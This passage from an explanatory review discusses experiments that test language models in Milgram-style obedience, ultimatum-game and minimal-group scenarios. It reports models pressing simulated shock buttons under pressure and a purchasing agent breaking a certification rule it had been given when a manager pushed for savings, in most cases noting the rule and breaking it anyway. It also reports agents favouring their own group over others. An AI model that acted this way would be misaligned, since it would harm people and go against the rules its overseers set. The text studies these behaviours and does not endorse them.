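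Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. The most agreeable teachers apologised to the learner and showed remorse. But agreeable people also tend to go along with others, which in Milgram's laboratory meant obeying the experimenter. The models seem to have linked cruelty to character, as did the psychiatrists who expected only an abnormal few to go to the end. Milgram's result was striking because so many ordinary people obeyed.

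The outcome of these stories also depends on which version of the model writes them. Zakazov and colleagues compared the May 2024 release of GPT-4o with the August 2024 update and found that the teachers in the newer version's stories were generally less prone to violence. Human obedience presumably did not change over those three months, so the difference came from the update to the model.

### Eleven models at the shock machine

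In a study published in May 2026, Pihlakas and Dagohoy came closer to having models take part directly. They tested 11 open models, which anyone can download. A program played the experimenter and the learner, Bob, using prewritten lines. The language model played the teacher, Alice, and answered in the first person. It had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" and could then add a comment.

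The machine had 12 buttons. Bob barely noticed the first two shocks and flinched at the next two. He said "Ouch" at buttons 5 and 6 and called the shocks very painful at 7 and 8. At 9 and 10 he begged the experimenter to stop, and at 11 he stopped responding. The experimenter answered each of the model's first five refusals in the session with a more insistent message, and a sixth refusal ended the session.

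This design is hard to classify. Alice has no personality or life story, so the setup does little to change the model's default character. But the model still answers under a human name, and the program wrote Alice's opening lines for it. The design is a minimal form of role-play, and its results are better evidence of the model's own behaviour than a story about Mr. Lopez is.

The researchers varied three things. They either kept the model's comments in the conversation or deleted them, leaving only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE". They either ended the experimenter's messages with Milgram's fourth prod or replaced it with a threat to shut the model down. In half of the conditions, the program pressed every second button itself and recorded the press as the model's choice. This gave eight conditions, with 30 sessions per model in each, or 2,640 sessions in all.

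According to the abstract, most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". But the entries in the paper's table of final shocks add up to 800 of 2,640 sessions (30%) in which the models pressed the last button. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no shutdown threat and no inserted presses, they did so in 65 of 330 sessions (20%), and three models accounted for 63 of those.

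| Model | Final button pressed, comments kept (of 30) | Average highest button, comments kept | Final button pressed, comments deleted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 28 | 11.9 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 10.8 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 10.4 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 9.0 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 8.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 7.4 | 18 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
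| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The abstract's claim holds for each model's most obedient session. In the condition nearest to Milgram's, nine of the 11 models pressed button 10 or higher at least once in 30 tries. But a model's most obedient session is weak evidence of what it usually does. MiniMax M2.5 counts as having reached the final shock because it did so once, but on average it stopped before completing one press. The typical model in this condition stopped at around button 7, when Bob first says that the shock was very painful.

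The models were therefore less obedient than Milgram's participants, although the two rates are not directly comparable. Milgram's learner fell silent with about ten switches left, so participants who reached 450 volts had to shock an unresponsive man repeatedly. Bob falls silent at button 11, so a model needs only one more press to reach the end. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that Milgram had 20 buttons, but he had 30, so the difference in the number of steps is larger than they suggest. They also ran no significance tests and tested no closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

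#### When a refusal turns into a press

Some of the recorded obedience may come from how the program running the sessions handled invalid replies. If a reply didn't follow the required format and the program couldn't find a decision in it, the program deleted the reply and asked again, up to ten times before ending the session. In the condition nearest to Milgram's, 38% of gpt-oss-120B's replies and 40% of gpt-oss-20B's were invalid. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, though they haven't checked.

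Repeated asking can make a reluctant model look obedient. Suppose a model refuses in the wrong format 80% of the time and answers "PRESSED" the other 20%. The chance that all ten replies are refusals is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the program records a press in the other 89% of cases. The 20 sessions in which gpt-oss-20B reached the last button may therefore overstate how willing it was to press.

The same thing could happen outside the experiment when a company uses a model to control other software. If a program accepts only certain replies and keeps prompting the model until it gets one, a model that objects in its own words may end up carrying out the instruction.

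#### The shutdown threat

The threat to shut the model down made almost no difference. With comments kept and no inserted presses, the models pressed the last button in 61 sessions with the threat and 65 without it. The other conditions also differed only slightly, as this table of final shocks shows. Each entry is out of 330 sessions.

| | Model makes every choice | Program inserts every second press |
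|---|---|---|
| Comments kept, no threat | 65 | 101 |
| Comments kept, shutdown threat | 61 | 103 |
| Comments deleted, no threat | 105 | 123 |
| Comments deleted, shutdown threat | 110 | 132 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy conclude that the models seem fairly resistant to shutdown threats. However, the threat was the experimenter's fifth message, so a model saw it only after refusing five times. In many sessions, the most obedient models didn't refuse often enough to see it, and the models that did see it were already refusing consistently. A threat at the start of the session would better test whether a model will harm someone to avoid being shut down. The threat also doesn't fit Alice's role, since a human teacher can't be shut down.

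The researchers also suggest that the threat may have made MiniMax M2.5 rebel. In the condition nearest to Milgram's, the model stopped earlier with the threat, and its average highest button fell from 0.8 to 0.5. But when the program inserted presses, the average rose with the threat, from 1.7 to 3.0, so the difference may be noise.

#### Continuing the pattern

Pihlakas and Dagohoy hypothesize that models keep pressing because they are continuing a pattern. By the middle of a session, the conversation contains a long run of orders, each followed by "PRESSED". The model may then write "PRESSED" again, much as it would write "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", without properly weighing what the next press would do to Bob.

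They compare this with two explanations of why Milgram's participants kept going. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which can lead people to justify what they have already done. The other is sunk cost, the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. The proposed mechanism in models would be simpler than either, because it would work on the words themselves.

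The hypothesis fits what happened when the researchers deleted the comments and left only the pattern of presses and refusals. The number of sessions that reached the last button rose from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3, which went from 0 to 18, and Gemma 3n, which went from 15 to 30, accounted for 33 of the 40 extra sessions. The increase also fits a more ordinary explanation. The comments contained the model's hesitations and reasons for concern, so deleting them removed information that might have led it to stop.

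Inserting presses raised the number of final shocks from 65 to 101, but it also halved the number of times the model could refuse. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of ending the session at each choice. It would reach the end in 0.9¹², or 28%, of sessions with 12 choices and in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of sessions with six. The number of final shocks could therefore nearly double without any change in how the model makes each choice.

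Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a better test, in which the model cannot see its earlier actions. If their hypothesis is right, the model should then obey less. Another option is to word each recorded press differently, which would keep the information about what the model had done but break up the repetition. The repeated sentences in Aher and colleagues' record of Mr. Lopez suggest that the question also applies to narrated versions, where a model can produce an obedient character just by continuing the list.

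The abstract says that models comply despite expressing distress, "just like human subjects did", but the researchers have seen such expressions in the logs without counting them. If a model presses mainly because "PRESSED" is the most likely next word, its obedience has a different cause from that of a person afraid to defy a scientist, even if the percentages match.

### Asking a model to imagine being human

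A second 2026 study found a much higher rate of obedience. Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, described it in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team gave Milgram's scenario to Google's Gemini, the Chinese model Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT. They told each model that it was the teacher in a memory experiment, with a real student in the next room, and that it should give a stronger shock after each wrong answer. They did not tell the models that the experiment was a simulation. In 79% of 80 runs, the model went to 450 volts.

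The models first took part as themselves. But if a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human, which turned the run into role-play. Any such run that then reached 450 volts counts towards the 79%, even though the model had refused when answering as itself. The interview does not give the number of such runs. If it was large, the study may show mainly that models will portray an obedient human when asked to, which Aher and colleagues had already found with GPT-3.

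Ben-Zion also asked the models afterwards to rate how moral their actions were. They consistently rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. He concludes that the models understood that what they had done was wrong and did it anyway. But the ratings, as he describes them, show only that the models could put the shocks in the right order, not that they judged they should have refused. Asking for the ratings before the experiment, or asking another copy of the model that had not given any shocks, could show whether taking part changes the answer.

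The gap between Ben-Zion's 79% and the 20% in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's comparable condition is too large to put down to chance, but the studies used different models, wording and ways of handling refusals, so it is hard to identify the cause. A model's name is also a poor guide to how often it will obey. Kimi K2.5 never pressed the last button in 240 sessions with Pihlakas and Dagohoy, while a Kimi model was one of the four in Ben-Zion's study. Neither number is a general rate of obedience for language models, though people often treat 65% as the rate for humans.

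### Models in subordinate jobs

The authority in Milgram's experiments was a scientist in a laboratory. A deployed model is more likely to encounter a boss, and some 2026 studies put models in jobs where someone outranks them.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), researchers gave two copies of a model roles of different status and had one ask the other for something that models should refuse to provide. The copy making the request had the higher status in one condition and the lower status in the other. GPT-5 then judged whether the reply complied with any part of the request. The models complied more often when they had the lower-status role, in line with the effect of status on people. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that the wider study covered six models, including versions of ChatGPT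 and Llama.

The stakes were often low. One request was for a dirty joke, which doesn't harm anyone the way a 450-volt shock would. The result is still relevant to Milgram's question, because the request stayed the same and only the requester's status changed. None of the model versions of Milgram's experiment made that comparison, so they can't separate the influence of authority from a general readiness to follow instructions.

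Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) came closer to direct participation in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They placed 12 models in a simulated company's chat system as a purchasing assistant called Penny. Penny was instructed to watch costs, but its instructions also included an environmental regulation that required purchases over $1,000 to go to certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Unlike Alice, Penny is a bot, so the models were playing a part that a company might really give them.

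When the prompt stated the rule as a command and added no other pressure, ten of the 12 models followed it every time. But the models often broke it when a manager asked them to put savings first. Across the different rule wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% of purchases, depending on the model. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and broke it anyway. This resembles Ben-Zion's finding, but here nobody asked the model to imagine being human.

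Deadlines, financial incentives and news of how other firms' purchasing bots had fared also led models to break the rule. For Gemini 3 Flash, mentioning a small, unlikely fine cut compliance with the rule from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model then treated breaking it as worth the fine. Much of what looks like obedience to a boss may therefore be a broader tendency to accept any reason for doing what saves money or finishes the task.

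### Obedience without hostility

Obedience means something different in an assistant than in a person. Milgram's participants were doing something they would not normally do, in a laboratory built to make refusing difficult. Developers train an assistant to follow instructions but also to refuse some harmful ones. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that these aims can conflict, and that a signal from inside the company can strengthen the tendency to help until it overrides the training to refuse. On that view, an assistant can press the button out of ordinary helpfulness that is too weakly restrained, without any hostility towards Bob.

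*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which tests 20 models on medical scenarios, similarly treats following an explicit but harmful order as a separate failure from bias and from inventing facts.

Two of Milgram's variations suggest how to tell obedience from hostility in a model. In one, the participant chooses the voltage. If a model picks low levels when free to choose and high ones under orders, as people did, the orders explain the high shocks. If it picks high levels without orders, that may indicate something closer to hostility. In the other variation, two other teachers refuse to continue, which would test whether the model follows them or the experimenter. Aher and colleagues, Zakazov and colleagues, and Pihlakas and Dagohoy used only the basic arrangement, in which the experimenter demands each shock, so their results can't distinguish obedience from a willingness to hurt.

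An obedient model can be dangerous without being hostile, because it may carry out the hostility of whoever gives it orders. Protection then has to come from limits on who can instruct it and what it will do for them. A model that became hostile when treated unfairly or threatened would be a different problem, since it could harm people without being told to. Testing for that requires experiments that provoke participants and let them choose how to respond.

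## Do models reject unfair offers as people do?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. The responder can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, both get nothing. A low offer is a mild provocation. The economist Werner Güth and two colleagues first ran the game in 1982, and it has since become a standard test of how people react to unfairness.

### What a refusal costs

If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, refusing costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. When the two play only once, refusing cannot win the responder a better offer next time, so someone who cared only about money would accept. A responder who refuses is therefore giving up $2 to retaliate.

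The price of retaliating rises with the offer. Refusing $1 takes $9 from the proposer, while refusing $4 takes only $6. Suppose the responder feels that each dollar an unfair proposer loses is worth k dollars. The responder then refuses an offer of x dollars when

k(10 − x) > x

Someone who refuses $2 but accepts $3 has a k between 2/8 and 3/7, so the most they would pay to take a dollar from the proposer is between 25 and 43 cents.

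*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses human studies for comparison in which proposers offer about 40% of the money on average and responders refuse about 16% of offers. Responders nearly always accept half or more, rarely accept a tenth or less, and often refuse offers below about 30%. Most participants in these studies were university students in Europe, North America and Israel, and results differ in other cultures. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that responders may also reject very generous offers because they find them manipulative.

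### The first simulated responders

In 2022, Aher and colleagues had GPT-3 models narrate the ultimatum game, testing every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 with 10,000 pairs of names. The smaller models accepted every amount about equally often. The largest model's acceptance rates were close to people's at each offer.

Acceptance rates also depended on the names. At an offer of $2, simulated men accepted about 60% of offers from women, while simulated women accepted about 20% of offers from men. Some human studies have found that men are more accepting of offers from women, but the evidence is inconsistent. The average matched human results even though it combined groups that differed by about 40 percentage points, so using the same model to study how men and women bargain would be risky.

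The game was probably also in GPT-3's training data. Aher and colleagues wrote new material for their other three experiments, but not for this one.

### One threshold instead of many

Zakazov and colleagues tested newer models as responders, running each condition 50 times. When they specified no personality, GPT-3.5 refused more often than people, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more often. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 came closer to the human results, but as the offer rose they switched from mostly refusing to mostly accepting much more abruptly than people did.

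People's acceptance rate rises gradually with the offer because they have different thresholds. Suppose that, of ten people, two would accept no less than $1, two no less than $2, and so on up to $5. Four of them accept $2, six accept $3 and eight accept $4. A model with a threshold of $3 in every run would have the same average threshold, but it would always reject $2 and always accept $3. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), researchers told a model to impersonate a human called Jerry, and its acceptance rate jumped from 20% to 90% between neighbouring offers.

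Personality prompts did not reliably produce more human-like variety. Zakazov and colleagues set agreeableness and openness at nine levels each. More agreeable responders accepted more offers, as in people. In every model, more open responders accepted fewer, the reverse of the human pattern.

Other studies suggest that some models accept lower offers than people do. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared four models with human data from an earlier study. They gave the models no character to play and asked each for the smallest share of $100 it would accept. DeepSeek-V3's answers did not differ significantly from people's, but the other three models named lower amounts. GPT-4o named $1 in all 100 runs.

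This is hard to reconcile with Zakazov and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o refused low offers. Wang and colleagues used a later release and a larger sum, and they asked the model to name a minimum rather than respond to a particular offer. People might also answer the two questions differently, but they would be unlikely to all name $1. GPT-4o still passed a test in which Wang and colleagues drew one model answer and one human answer at a time and asked which looked more human. Such a test cannot detect that a model gives the same answer every time.

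### Over-fair proposers

As proposers, many models are more generous than people. Bin Tareaf tested 12 small open models and compared them with a human average offer of 40%. Seven models offered between 47% and 51% on average, one offered 60%, one matched the human average, and three offered 20% to 22%. Of the four models Wang and colleagues tested, only the small Qwen model offered significantly more than people.

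*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, varied the amount of money and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Some models played almost as if they cared only about money, some played like people, and some offered more than half the money. The choices differed between models but were predictable from the stakes and the type of opponent.

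An offer of half is ambiguous. A proposer might make it out of fairness or fear of refusal, and a model might make it because "50/50" is the most common split in its training text. The responder's choices are easier to interpret, because a researcher can change the payoff for refusing and see whether the model's answers change.

### When refusing pays

Bin Tareaf gave responders a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In the ordinary version, responders who refused got nothing. In the altered version, they got 40 points, so a responder who wanted only points should refuse any offer below 40. A model repeating the familiar human pattern would still start accepting at around 30.

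Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, responded as the payoffs required. It was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The table lists some of the other models and the highest offer each typically refused.

| Responder | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
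|---|---|---|
| A player who wants only points | None | 37 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |

Qwen3 32B had no threshold for refusing offers in the ordinary game. When refusing earned 40 points, it began to refuse low offers, but only up to about the human threshold, and it still accepted offers of 33 and 37. Qwen2.5 14B became more willing to accept low offers when refusing them became profitable. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, and two other models refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game.

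An average refusal rate would not show any of this. A model that refuses 16% of offers might be weighing fairness against money, repeating a number it has read, or answering almost at random. These were small models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better. But the same check is easy to run on any model, and without it, a human-like refusal rate is weak evidence of a human-like reaction.

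The wording of the prompt also affects how models play. Two of Bin Tareaf's models changed their average offer by almost half of the total when he presented the same information in a different format. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models played each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, and in one version of the prompt the responder's earnings differed significantly between languages. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models refuse low offers unless the prompt explicitly tells them to maximise their earnings.

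### Making the responder angry

If people refuse unfair offers partly because the offers upset them, their mood before the game should matter. Human studies have found that sad responders refuse unfair offers more often than responders in a happy or neutral mood, and that disgust also increases refusals. Researchers have tried to produce similar shifts in models by describing an emotion in the prompt or by changing the model's internal activity while it answers.

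*The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (2024) reports early tests in which induced emotions changed GPT-3.5's play in bargaining games much as they change people's. They had little effect on GPT-4, although anger could disrupt its play. Mozikov, Severin and colleagues tested more models and games in *EAI* and found that emotions often affected the models differently from people. Cooperation sometimes fell even when the induced emotion was positive.

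Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a closer match in a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B. Sadness and disgust both made it refuse more unfair offers, as they do in people. But across their other tasks, describing an emotion in the prompt often had an extreme effect. For example, the model never gambled after a prompt that induced mild fear. Changing its internal activity produced more gradual but less reliable shifts.

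Their account of the difference helps interpret any prompted emotion. In one of their examples, the model identifies a gamble as the better choice but avoids it because the user wants it to show fear. A model told that it is angry may likewise refuse an offer because that is how angry people behave. That would be closer to role-play than to a change in how it weighs the offer.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, altered the model's internal activity instead of using prompts. They collected texts about events that had made people feel anger, sadness, fear and other emotions, and worked out how the model's internal activity differed between them. They then added that difference while the model played, and measured how much its choices changed and how much of the change went in the direction that human research predicts. If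 anger makes 30 of 100 responders switch from accepting to refusing and 10 switch the other way, the total change is 0.40, but the net change in the predicted direction is 0.20.

When emotions were induced in models playing the responder in the ultimatum game, Zamba2 2.7B's choices changed by 0.46 in total and 0.33 in the human direction. Gemma 3 4B's changed by 0.28 in total but less than 0.02 in the human direction, so emotion changed its choices without making them more human. As a control, Lin and colleagues also added random changes to the models' activity. Averaged over all their games, Llama 3.2 1B's choices changed by 0.35 under either kind of change, but only the emotional changes moved them towards the human pattern, and only slightly. A change in behaviour after an emotion is induced is therefore poor evidence on its own that the emotion caused it.

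Reasoning before answering increased the total change in 18 of 23 models, perhaps because writing out reasons reinforces a small initial push.

#### Anger without an instruction to be angry

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied the emotions that models report in response to unfairness itself. In their game, which is related to the ultimatum game, the participant is a bystander. One player divides 30 points with another, and the participant, who has 10 points, can wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round. Liu and colleagues compared 4,068 simulated participants with 1,159 people.

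People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. Overall, the models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. Cost affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to cost than the other two models did.

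Liu and colleagues also asked some participants, but not others, to rate their feelings before deciding. This made both people and models punish more. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. They see this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides models' moral decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a very negative rating then writes a decision that fits it. Asking the model to rate how a typical observer would feel could help separate the two explanations. If that raised punishment just as much, the effect would not depend on the model reporting its own feelings.

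A bystander has lost nothing, so punishing the divider is closer to enforcing a rule than to retaliating. The results are still relevant to retaliation because they show models responding to slightly unfair splits as strongly as to very unfair ones.

### A sacrifice with nothing to lose

A person who refuses a $2 offer gives up $2, but a model loses no money by refusing, so its refusal may be only a statement that the offer is unfair. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers cannot pay models, and they quote a model's response from an earlier study, which objected that it could not accept tokens as payment.

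The formula for refusals can be extended to show why this matters. Let w be the weight that the responder puts on its own money. It refuses an unfair offer when

k(10 − x) > wx

For a person who cares about money in the ordinary way, w is 1. If a model puts no weight on its own earnings, w is 0, and even a slight dislike of unfairness makes it refuse every unfair offer, however much money it gives up. That resembles the all-or-nothing punishment that Liu and colleagues found. A model with no dislike of unfairness has a k of 0 and accepts anything, as GPT-4o did when it named $1. People fall between these extremes because they care about both their earnings and fairness.

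Researchers often respond by stating the stakes in the prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, tells the responder that its tokens "have real monetary value". The prompt then resembles the instructions that people get, but the model still has nothing to lose. Wang and colleagues found that hypothetical payment made little difference to how consistently models chose when dividing points between accounts, but they did not vary payment in the ultimatum game.

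Human experiments have a similar problem, which weakens the objection somewhat, since it is still unsettled how much people's behaviour changes when the money is hypothetical. But a person imagining the loss of $2 has spent money before, while a model has only descriptions of spending it.

A choice can reveal a trade-off even when nobody gets paid. If a model tries to earn points in other games, refuses unfair offers in this one, and refuses less often when refusing loses it more points, it is treating the points as something it gives up by refusing. The reasoning model in Bin Tareaf's study passed part of this test, because its refusals followed the payoffs. But when refusing earns 40 points, a model that refuses an offer of 20 gains points, so that refusal isn't evidence of sacrifice. A stronger test would let the model exchange its points later for something it needs to finish a task,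 and measure whether it still gives them up to punish an unfair proposer.

Companies and individuals may also have models bargain for them, and a model that refuses a $2 offer then loses its user real money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), people judged such refusals no less appropriate than refusals by a human. They may be less tolerant of a model that refuses far more often than they would.

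The proposer loses $8 whether or not the responder loses anything by refusing. People limit their retaliation partly because they lose something by it. A model that loses nothing could retaliate over a 16–14 split as readily as over a 20–10 one, so it would need some other restraint, such as its training or limits on what it can do.

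## Do group labels, assigned roles and threats make models hostile?

An unfair offer gives someone a reason to retaliate. Social psychologists have argued that people can also turn against one another because they belong to different groups, hold power over someone or feel threatened. Researchers have recreated all three situations with language models. Many models favour their own group, and some write abusive dialogue when they play a prison guard. There is much less evidence that a label, a role or a threat makes a model hostile when it isn't playing a part. Several of the newest models don't favour a group just because they share its name.

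### Favouring a meaningless group

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel split schoolboys into two groups on a trivial basis and asked them to divide rewards between other boys, identified only by number and group. No boy could give anything to himself, and the groups had no history and nothing to compete for. The boys still tended to favour their own group. Psychologists call this the minimal-group experiment. Later studies found the same bias across cultures and ages, as Lee (2026) notes in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*.

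Participants choose a column from a payoff matrix, a grid in which each column is one way of rewarding two people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a matrix with 13 columns, and the table shows five of them. Wang, Gu and colleagues are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied bargaining.

| Column | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
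|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the first person | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Points for the second person | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 17 |

Someone who ignores groups will mostly choose columns near the middle, where both people get 12 points. If the first person belongs to the chooser's group and the second doesn't, column 4 gives 15 points to the insider and 9 to the outsider. The researcher compares these choices with those people make when both recipients belong to the same group. Without that comparison, a habit of picking options near the start of a list would look like group bias.

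Wang and colleagues ran this experiment with 64 agents, each a language model with a written profile and a memory of earlier rounds. They used three families of matrices, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. The table gives the average column the agents chose, where lower numbers mean more favouritism.

| Outsider's loss per point gained by the insider | Both recipients from the chooser's group | One recipient from each group, all agents | One recipient from each group, other group human |
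|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents. When the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared.

The abstract says that bias against humans persists when agents are uncertain whether the others are human. The runs in which the bias returned went further, because the researchers had planted a false belief that the others were not human. An attacker can corrupt an agent's beliefs about who the others are, and the agent may then stop treating real people fairly.

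#### A learned norm over a learned bias?

Wang and colleagues think that the models absorbed a bias towards their own group from human writing, but also learned a norm of treating people well, which holds the bias back only when the models believe a human is present.

The results allow for simpler explanations. Wang and colleagues described each agent as a student at the same school, which makes the all-agent version a form of role-play. A model that has read about Tajfel's schoolboys, or about school rivalries in general, might favour its own side because a student in such a story would. The human version also changed how the groups were formed, as well as who was in the other group. The researchers split the agents at random in the all-agent version, but in the human version they put all 64 agents in one group and humans in the other, so the division was no longer arbitrary. A model may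 also guess that a question about how it treats humans is a test.

The return of the bias is weak evidence that the agents were suppressing a bias against people. An agent that believes it is dealing only with other agents is in the same situation as in the all-agent version, and behaves the same way. These results don't show an agent discriminating against someone it took to be human. The practical danger is that an agent could mistake a person for another agent and discriminate against them.

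*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) offers some independent support for the idea that models treat human outsiders differently from other outsiders. The researchers gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them the answers of seven other participants, who had all given the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The rate rose to 16.4% when the seven belonged to the model's own arbitrary group ("Blue") and fell to 4.2% when they belonged to the other group ("Green"). But when the model was in a group of AI assistants and the seven were humans, the rate was 11.8%, not significantly below the rate without labels.

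Soffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Post-training may have taught the models to defer to people, which would fit Wang and colleagues' account. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, so adding the label "human" would change little. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the group effects. The group effects were also far smaller than those in a 1990 human study by Abrams and colleagues. People in that study went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from the other.

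#### Favouritism or hostility

Wang and colleagues' matrices can't show whether the agents wanted to help insiders or hurt outsiders, because any column that gives the insider more points gives the outsider fewer. Tajfel also used matrices that could separate these motives. Suppose the options run from 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider up to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. Someone who only wants to help the insider will choose 19 and 25. Someone who chooses 7 and 1 gives up 12 of the insider's points to leave the outsider with less. Tajfel's participants often gave up some of their own group's points to stay ahead of the other group.

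Across the three matrix families, the agents showed the least favouritism where the outsider lost two points for each point the insider gained (an average column of 4.67), and the most where the outsider lost only half a point (2.84). An agent that wanted to hurt outsiders should show the most favouritism where the outsider loses most. The agents' favouritism instead seems to weaken as the harm to outsiders grows. Even so, the agents' average choice in the first matrix corresponds to a gain of about 5 points for the insider and a loss of about 6 for the outsider, when both could have had zero.

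### "We are" and "They are"

The most direct evidence that models learn group bias from text comes from sentence completion. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" and found patterns of bias similar to those of humans.

In the 2023 version of the study, 56 models each wrote 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. A model showed "ingroup solidarity" if its "We are" sentences were more likely to be positive than its "They are" sentences, and "outgroup hostility" if its "They are" sentences were more likely to be negative. The researchers measured both with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, if 200 of 1,000 "They are" sentences and 100 of 1,000 "We are"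 sentences are negative, the odds of a negative sentence are 200 to 800 (0.25) and 100 to 900 (about 0.11), which gives an odds ratio of 2.25 for outgroup hostility.

Of the 56 models, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. One of the six that did not show hostility was a very small base model. The other five were Google's text-bison and the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ models, which suggests that post-training can reduce the bias.

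A base model's "They are" sentences mostly reflect how people write about "them", and people often use "they" when they complain about someone. In this test, "They are late again" counts as much towards hostility as a sentence full of contempt. The results show that the training text contains material from which a model could learn group hostility, but not that a model would treat an outsider badly. Hu and colleagues measured a tendency in language, and finding out whether it affects decisions would take a different kind of experiment.

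### Copying what the group does

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran the largest test of this kind, with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. She placed agents in small societies, usually of eight, and split them into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, and Chen changed one thing at a time, such as whether the group labels were visible or the agent could see what had happened before.

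Chen's first finding undermines much of the earlier work. In the usual version of the task, the agent can't keep any points, so it loses nothing by giving them away. A label alone then had a large effect on many models, even when the groups had no history. When Chen let the agents keep points for themselves, the typical effect among those models fell from about 6 points in ten to about 2. For GPT-4.1 mini, just deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Chen concludes that a choice between two groups invites a model to act out its membership when the model gives up nothing by choosing.

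As in the ultimatum game, the agents gave up nothing real in either version, so the change in their answers shows how much these results depend on the way a researcher describes the choice.

Chen's second finding concerns what agents see. In some runs, she replaced the ten rounds with a history she had written. In one history, each group favoured its own members. In another, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows the points agents gave to the insider minus the points they gave to the outsider, out of ten.

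| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | After seeing each group favour itself | After seeing its own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

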